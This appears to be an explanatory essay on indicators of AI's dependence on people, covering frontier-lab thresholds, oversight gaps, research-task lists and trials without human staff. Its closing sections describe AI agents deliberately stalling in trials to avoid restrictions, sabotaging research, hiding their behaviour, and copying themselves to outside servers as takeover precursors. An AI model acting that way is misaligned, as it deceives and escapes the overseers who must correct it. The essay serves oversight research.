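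METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier, 2025 version of Anthropic's policy indicates what such a threshold was for. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the policy required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing it, and called for a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals.

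OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels. The lower level applies when a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a higher standard of security. The upper level applies if a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

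Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also separates acceleration from automation. It gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. It defines full automation as the ability to replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost. Full automation calls for stronger protection against theft. The company reviews the safety case before using such models widely inside Google.

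The acceleration thresholds depend heavily on the baseline. A company could be progressing at twice its 2020–2024 pace but still be well short of twice its fastest rate before AI began to help. However, a company can measure its progress against these thresholds using records of past models. The automation thresholds are closer to Cotra's removal test because they concern whether a model could replace people, but a company can't determine this from its rate of progress.

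### Why none of these is a removal test

All four methods show AI doing much more in 2026 than a year earlier. In both METR's new tests and its study of Anthropic, people still matter most in work that needs judgement and in the most important parts of training. But the methods are not independent. METR carried out most of this work, and its time horizons and its estimate of Anthropic's pace both rely mainly on tasks with clear answers, so a general weakness of such tasks would affect both.

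They also leave the same quantity unmeasured:

| Method | What it compares | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | AI and people on the same set tasks | Whether AI could choose and define the tasks |
| Trials and surveys | People with AI and people without it | What AI would do without people |
| Anthropic's index | Work Claude leads and work people lead | Whether Claude's share would continue without supervision |
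| METR's assessment | Progress now and progress earlier | How much of today's progress needs people |

In the "nearly independent" stage of the hypothetical research team described earlier, the agents have made the team ten times as productive, which is about what Cotra infers for Anthropic's researchers, and losing the people would reduce output by 20%. A team whose agents completed nothing by themselves could have the same tenfold gain, but losing its people would stop all output. Even an accurate survey of how much the AI helps could not tell the two teams apart.

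To find out, a laboratory would have to remove people from some of its research and let the agents continue without them. This would be expensive if the agents failed. It could also be dangerous if they succeeded, as OpenAI discovered when its agents compromised its research systems. A short test would be misleading because the agents would spend the first few days following plans that people had already made.

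## Which remaining dependencies could serve as warning signs

People can watch for smaller changes that come before a dangerous loss of AI's dependence on them, even if no laboratory ever removes its staff to see what happens. A warning indicator is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly and that changes while they still have time to act. Most current figures describe how capable AI is or how much work it does, which doesn't necessarily make them useful as warnings.

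### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator meets five conditions:

- Someone can measure it again in the same way, so that a change in the number reflects a change in the world.
- It moves before the danger arrives, by at least as long as a response would take.
- Companies and AI systems would find it hard to fake.
- People outside the company can see it or check it.
- It does more than follow prices.

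These conditions often conflict. Conversations with researchers can reveal a change very early, but a company can choose which researchers speak. A power plant run entirely by robots would be almost impossible to fake, but much of the change would already have happened by the time it opened.

The condition about prices matters because companies automate when it saves money. The economists Jones and Tonetti show that when automation is gradual, firms switch a task from workers to machines exactly when the two cost the same. A surge in robot purchases may therefore mean only that robots have become cheaper, even if they could have done the job for years. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and assume that machines can't do a job because people are still on the payroll to do it, since machines may be able to take over tomorrow at a slightly higher cost.

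### Milestones that unlock others

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for deciding what to watch. They call early-warning milestones canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers choose an event they are worried about and ask experts what would have to happen first. They ask about things the experts know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher, for example, describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and the interviewers turn each limit into a milestone.
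2. The experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the way to something important. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful work. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, so their map is only an illustration. They identified three canaries from it. The first was the ability to represent things in separate, reusable parts, which they expected to support mathematical reasoning, grammar and memory. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as other people's intentions.

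Five years later, it is hard to say whether the first canary has appeared. AI has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that agents still lagged behind people in flexible long-term memory. Researchers could argue about this milestone indefinitely because nobody can directly observe how a model represents things. An event that people can directly observe would be a better canary.

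The method could also be applied to AI's need for people. A good candidate for a physical warning sign would be robots that can repair other robots. Lee's main doubt about large robot fleets is the number of repairs they would need, so this ability would make it easier to automate mines, power plants and chip factories at the same time. In research, a candidate would be an agent that reliably notices when its own experiment has gone wrong, which would allow longer unsupervised projects and make AI feedback more trustworthy. Experts might draw the map differently, but both milestones are at least observable.

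Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a canary could come too late, because one advance might lead to the next almost immediately. They also warn that a map of what AI still lacks could help developers decide what to build. They still prefer an imperfect map to leaving each researcher to guess, and a few false alarms to a missed warning.

### Spending, time and oversight

The most detailed list of indicators for AI research comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They propose 14 metrics, most of which companies would have to collect themselves. One is capital's share of research spending:

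capital share = computing costs for research / all research spending × 100

As AI takes over research work, companies should spend relatively more on chips and less on people, which would raise their capital share, the proportion of spending that goes to computing. This share is easy to calculate because companies already keep the accounts, but it can also rise because computing gets more expensive. Suppose a laboratory spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, mostly staff, so its capital share is 80%. The share rises to 89% if agents replace half the staff and the other costs fall to $1 billion, but it also rises to 89% if nobody leaves and the price of computing doubles.

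*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions a comparison that largely avoids this problem. It is the ratio of computing power used for experiments designed mainly by people to computing power used for those designed mainly by AI. Both kinds of experiment use the same chips, so a change in chip prices should not affect the ratio much. The ratio would also show how far a company's leaders trust AI to choose experiments, provided the company labels the experiments honestly.

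Chan and colleagues also want to know how researchers spend their time. Software could sort the activity on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI output. A shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and many staff would object to being watched.

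If the time log shows that researchers are spending less time checking AI's work, the work may have improved, or the researchers may have stopped reading it carefully. To distinguish these cases, Chan and colleagues propose tracking the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it.

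For example, if reviewers have 2,000 hours a month to check 4,000 changes to a company's code, they can spend half an hour on each. If agents increase the number of changes eightfold, the same reviewers have less than four minutes for each. The gap between the checking needed and the checking reviewers can do grows unless the agents make fewer mistakes or AI takes over some of the checking.

Nobody can measure the gap directly in hours, but a company can look for its effects. It can randomly sample AI-written code and analyses and record what kind of review each received, what defects people later found, and how long it took to find them. If the amount of review stays the same and defects increase, the work needs more oversight than before. A company can also test its monitoring by instructing a model to sabotage an experiment in a closed test environment and seeing how often the monitoring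 catches the attempt.

These measures are valuable because they describe people's control over AI, which people can lose while AI still depends on them. A laboratory could need its researchers for years after they had lost track of what its agents were doing.

The number of researchers a company employs is a less useful warning sign. Chan and colleagues expect each researcher to become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without researchers entirely. Toner and colleagues suggest watching which kinds of staff companies hire. A company that lays off junior engineers while it recruits research scientists probably expects AI to take over engineering first.

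### Lists of research tasks

The CSET report grew out of a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They arranged AI research tasks on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Several benchmarks existed for engineering and a few for experiments, but the report identified none for the top two rungs.

That is a serious weakness, because people are likely to be needed longest on the top rungs. There may be little evidence about strategy until shortly before AI can do everything. As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. This would work only if the rungs were about equally far apart, and nobody knows whether they are.

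They also mark which indicators seem easiest to collect and which would be most valuable. Only three get both marks: the length of the tasks AI can complete, measurements of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. They consider two others valuable but hard to measure: whether AI can do messy work with unclear goals, and whether it can learn new facts and skills as it works.

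Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks is much more detailed. Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At 2, AI speeds up part of the work, but a person directs it and reviews everything. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Researchers could repeat the ratings and track the share of tasks at each level.

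Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective, but counting tasks would be a problem even with better ratings. If AI can do 59 of 60 tasks alone, but the last one is essential and only people can do it, AI alone produces nothing. When AI learns that task, the score rises from 98% to 100%, while output without people rises from zero to something substantial. Chan and colleagues likewise note that automating the final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress but barely change their own metrics.

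The lowest scores deserve the most attention. If the list is complete, AI can't do the whole job until it scores 5 on every essential task, however high its average is. But some tasks exist only because people do the research. Epoch's example is writing a memo to summarise key findings, which AIs might not need if they can share information in other ways. AI could also make progress in ways unlike human research, which the list would miss.

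### Counting the people AI needs

The most direct indicator for the physical world is the number of people the current AI population needs. In a debate with Lee, Cotra proposes tracking this number as it shrinks, once someone has mapped the AI production stack.

The number could give a long warning if someone measured it regularly. Suppose the danger level is 3,000 people, which an AI might be able to recruit or coerce. How early the alarm has to go off depends on how fast the number is falling and how long a response takes:

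alarm level = danger level × 10^(response time / time for a tenfold fall)

If the number falls tenfold every two years and governments need three years to respond, the alarm level is 3,000 × 10^1.5, or about 95,000 people. If governments waited until the number reached 10,000, they would have about a year left.

Nobody has yet mapped where human work enters the AI supply chain, but some of the data exists. Governments compile input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *AI industrial takeoff*, an analysis of how fast an economy without human workers could grow, uses these tables to calculate how quickly that economy's machinery could reproduce itself. The same tables could help in making the map.

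Chan and colleagues mention a measure of this kind by the economist Philip Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share. It covers human labour anywhere in the supply chain, whereas the ordinary capital share stops at the company's own accounts. Suppose a data-centre company spends 5 cents of every dollar on wages and 95 cents on chips, power and buildings. It looks almost fully automated. But if its suppliers spend 30% of their income on wages, another 28.5 cents go to workers one step back, and following the suppliers' own suppliers would add more. Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*

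Measures based on money can still miss strict dependence. A technician whose wages are a thousandth of a plant's costs may be the only person who can restart it. The most detailed American tables also appear only every five years. The tables could show where to look, but someone would still have to ask at each kind of site how long it could run without its staff.

Lee prefers to watch humanoid robots, especially their number, their cost and how easily people can repair them. If robotics advanced rapidly but humanoids stayed few, that would suggest to him that people were still essential for the parts of jobs that specialised machines can't do. Cotra thinks specialised machines could also account for much of the fall in the number of people needed. She would also like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. The number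 of people needed works as a warning sign under either view, because it falls whichever kind of machine replaces them.

### Trials without people

The most direct indicator for AI research would be a trial in which agents run a limited project by themselves. Chan and colleagues propose something close to this, a comparison of people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone on the same research tasks. Applying Cotra's thresholds requires those three results.

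Suppose a mixed team produces 12 sound results in a month, the people alone produce 3, and the agents alone produce 2. The agents have reached adequacy on this project but not parity, which they would reach once they outperformed the people alone.

A convincing trial would have to last several weeks and start without a human plan, so that the agents could not just finish what people had begun. It should include some open-ended projects, since agents do best when the goal comes with a score. Observers could stop the trial but not help the agents. The agents should work on an isolated network and on small models, so that a success would not produce a dangerous new system. An outside evaluator should choose the projects and judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

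One trial would settle very little. An agent that succeeds on 26% of projects would fail ten in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that agents can't do the work. By the same standard, 30 failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 10%. In the earlier experiment in which agents wrote research papers, each agent had $3,000 to spend on models. Thirty projects at that budget would cost $90,000, plus chips and reviewers' time, which a leading laboratory could easily afford every few months.

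The team without AI might be the hardest to arrange, since METR found that many developers no longer want to work without it. A laboratory that left this team out could still learn whether agents can manage alone, but not when they had reached parity.

Companies can run similar trials on physical sites. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 850 servers off the Orkney Islands for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land, partly because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to jostle the equipment. They were ordinary servers rather than AI chips, and people maintained the grid that powered them. A site can therefore run unattended for years while its supply chain depends on people as much as before. It would be more alarming if machines at the site also replaced the broken parts.

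### An indicator for each dependence

The proposals can be combined into one indicator for each of the five main things that people supply:

| Dependence | Measure | Alarming movement | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | How much worse a model gets without new human text or recordings | The loss approaches zero, even for physical skills | Developers; universities for small models | Old human writing still supports the model |
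| Labels | How often experts overturn an AI grader's verdict on work that no program can check | Experts stop finding errors as the work gets harder | Developers and auditors | Experts may have stopped understanding the work |
| Engineering | How long agents make progress on a project without people | From days to months | Laboratories with an outside evaluator | People chose a project that suits agents |
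| Direction | How well projects chosen by agents turn out, compared with projects chosen by researchers | Agents' choices do as well over a year or more | Laboratories, with independent judges | Few projects, and luck matters |
| Physical upkeep | How many people a given AI population needs | From millions towards thousands | Statistical agencies, grid operators, researchers | A low total may hide specialists nobody can replace |

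Measured against the five conditions, they differ a great deal:

| Dependence | Repeatable | Early enough | Hard to fake | Visible to outsiders | Independent of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | No | Fairly | For small models | Yes |
| Labels | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Engineering | Yes | Yes | With an outside evaluator | If companies agree | Yes |
| Direction | Slowly | Doubtful | No | Rarely | Yes |
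| Physical upkeep | Yes | For extinction | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |

Physical upkeep is the best warning sign of the five dependencies. Power plants, mines and robot factories are large and hard to hide, and many companies and governments already keep records of who works in them. It also bears directly on extinction, because an AI that needs people for upkeep could not kill everyone and keep running. The measure depends partly on prices, because estimates of who is "needed" tend to start from who is employed. It would change early enough to warn of extinction, but not early enough to warn of a takeover.

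AI's dependence on human engineers could serve as a warning sign if an outsider attends the trials. It is the most useful indicator of how fast AI might improve, and the trials would give a result before a company had any commercial reason to replace its staff.

The other dependencies are weaker warning signs. AI needs less and less new human text, but this gives little warning because people had almost no control over AI through their writing. Data for physical skills is an exception, since a shortage of it still slows progress in robotics. The measure for labels is a good test of whether AI graders are reliable, but a company could choose easy cases, and experts who find no errors may be unable to spot them.

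Choosing a research direction is the most frustrating dependency to use as a warning sign. It may be the last part of research to need people, so the end of that need would matter a lot. But a good measurement takes a year or more, and it provides little evidence about the models that have since replaced the ones tested. Choices whose results are known within a week are easier to score. Improvement on these would be worth watching, though it may not carry over to larger choices.

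### If nobody notices adequacy

Cotra herself points out in Planned Obsolescence that AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand research over to it that early. This is the most serious objection to measuring adequacy.

Trials in which agents work without human help are the best source of warning, because a laboratory can run one long before replacing anyone would make business sense. The trials don't have to identify the exact day when agents can do without people. If agents stalled after three days in one trial, two weeks in the next and two months in a third, the trend would be a warning. A laboratory that refuses to run trials would still miss it.

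The number of people AI still needs would also be hard to estimate. Cotra expects an ambiguous period before AI becomes self-sufficient, during which honest estimates might range from 2,000 to two million.

Governments could decide in advance to act on the low end of the range of estimates. This would cause false alarms, which would be acceptable if the response were closer monitoring but harmful if it were a halt to all AI research. Governments would do better to respond mildly to the low estimate and strongly to the middle one.

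More data may not end such disagreements. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid automation and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could blame a lack of general intelligence and the other could blame the software tools. People can help by saying beforehand what would change their minds, as Cotra and Lee did. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoid robots spread faster than he predicts, and Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

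### If companies hide or manage the numbers

A few companies hold most of the best data on AI research. Toner and colleagues say these companies release little of it because collecting it takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and they have an incentive to publish the parts that attract investors. Governments can be secretive too. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public still did not know in August which models the American framework for frontier AI covered, and the process for testing them may be classified.

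Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outsiders could also estimate computing budgets and staff numbers from public sources. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies publish information on automation trends, and that Congress pass a law covering transparency about risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The institute also wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

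A disclosure law has drawbacks. Some participants in the CSET workshop had found companies quite willing to share information informally, and a strict law could make the companies' lawyers more cautious. The law could also require numbers that nobody knows how to produce. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. Asking for simple records such as computing use, while researchers develop better tests, seems more realistic than waiting for perfect metrics. If companies still refuse, outsiders can at least monitor AI's physical dependencies.

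Companies will also have a reason to manipulate any number that triggers restrictions. They could understate how much work they have automated, or keep a few employees to approve everything an agent does. A list of what agents may do without permission would then look reassuring, even if nobody read the requests before approving them.

Such a company would be easier to catch with several indicators than with one. If its rules require a person to approve every experiment, but its time records show that approvals take ten seconds each, something is wrong. Surprise inspections and trials run by outsiders would help too. A determined company could falsify all of its records, but more employees would have to know, and those with whistleblower protection could report it.

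AI systems might also manipulate the measurements. An agent that knew success in a trial would lead to restrictions could deliberately stall, making it seem to need people when it didn't. Evaluators could reward success and look for signs of deliberate failure, but neither precaution is certain to work. Physical indicators, such as working robot factories, are less vulnerable to this because they don't depend on how an agent performs on a test.

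### If takeover comes first

Cotra considers it plausible that an AI could take power while it still needs millions of workers, in which case counting the people it needs would give no warning. Indicators of oversight are more relevant to this danger. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record each time an AI tries to sabotage research or hide its behaviour, and survey how far they rely on AI for their most important decisions. A rise in both would be worrying no matter how many people AI still needed. But an AI capable of taking over might also be able to avoid detection, so a low count of incidents is poor evidence of safety.

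In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that self-sufficiency could also help forecast a takeover. An AI trying to seize power would probably also try to depend less on people, so she proposes watching for signs of this. An agent might, for example, copy itself to an outside server, or arrange repairs and power for machines its developer didn't know about. Such attempts could appear years before AI was able to survive alone, though an AI that expected people to automate its upkeep anyway would have little reason to risk one.
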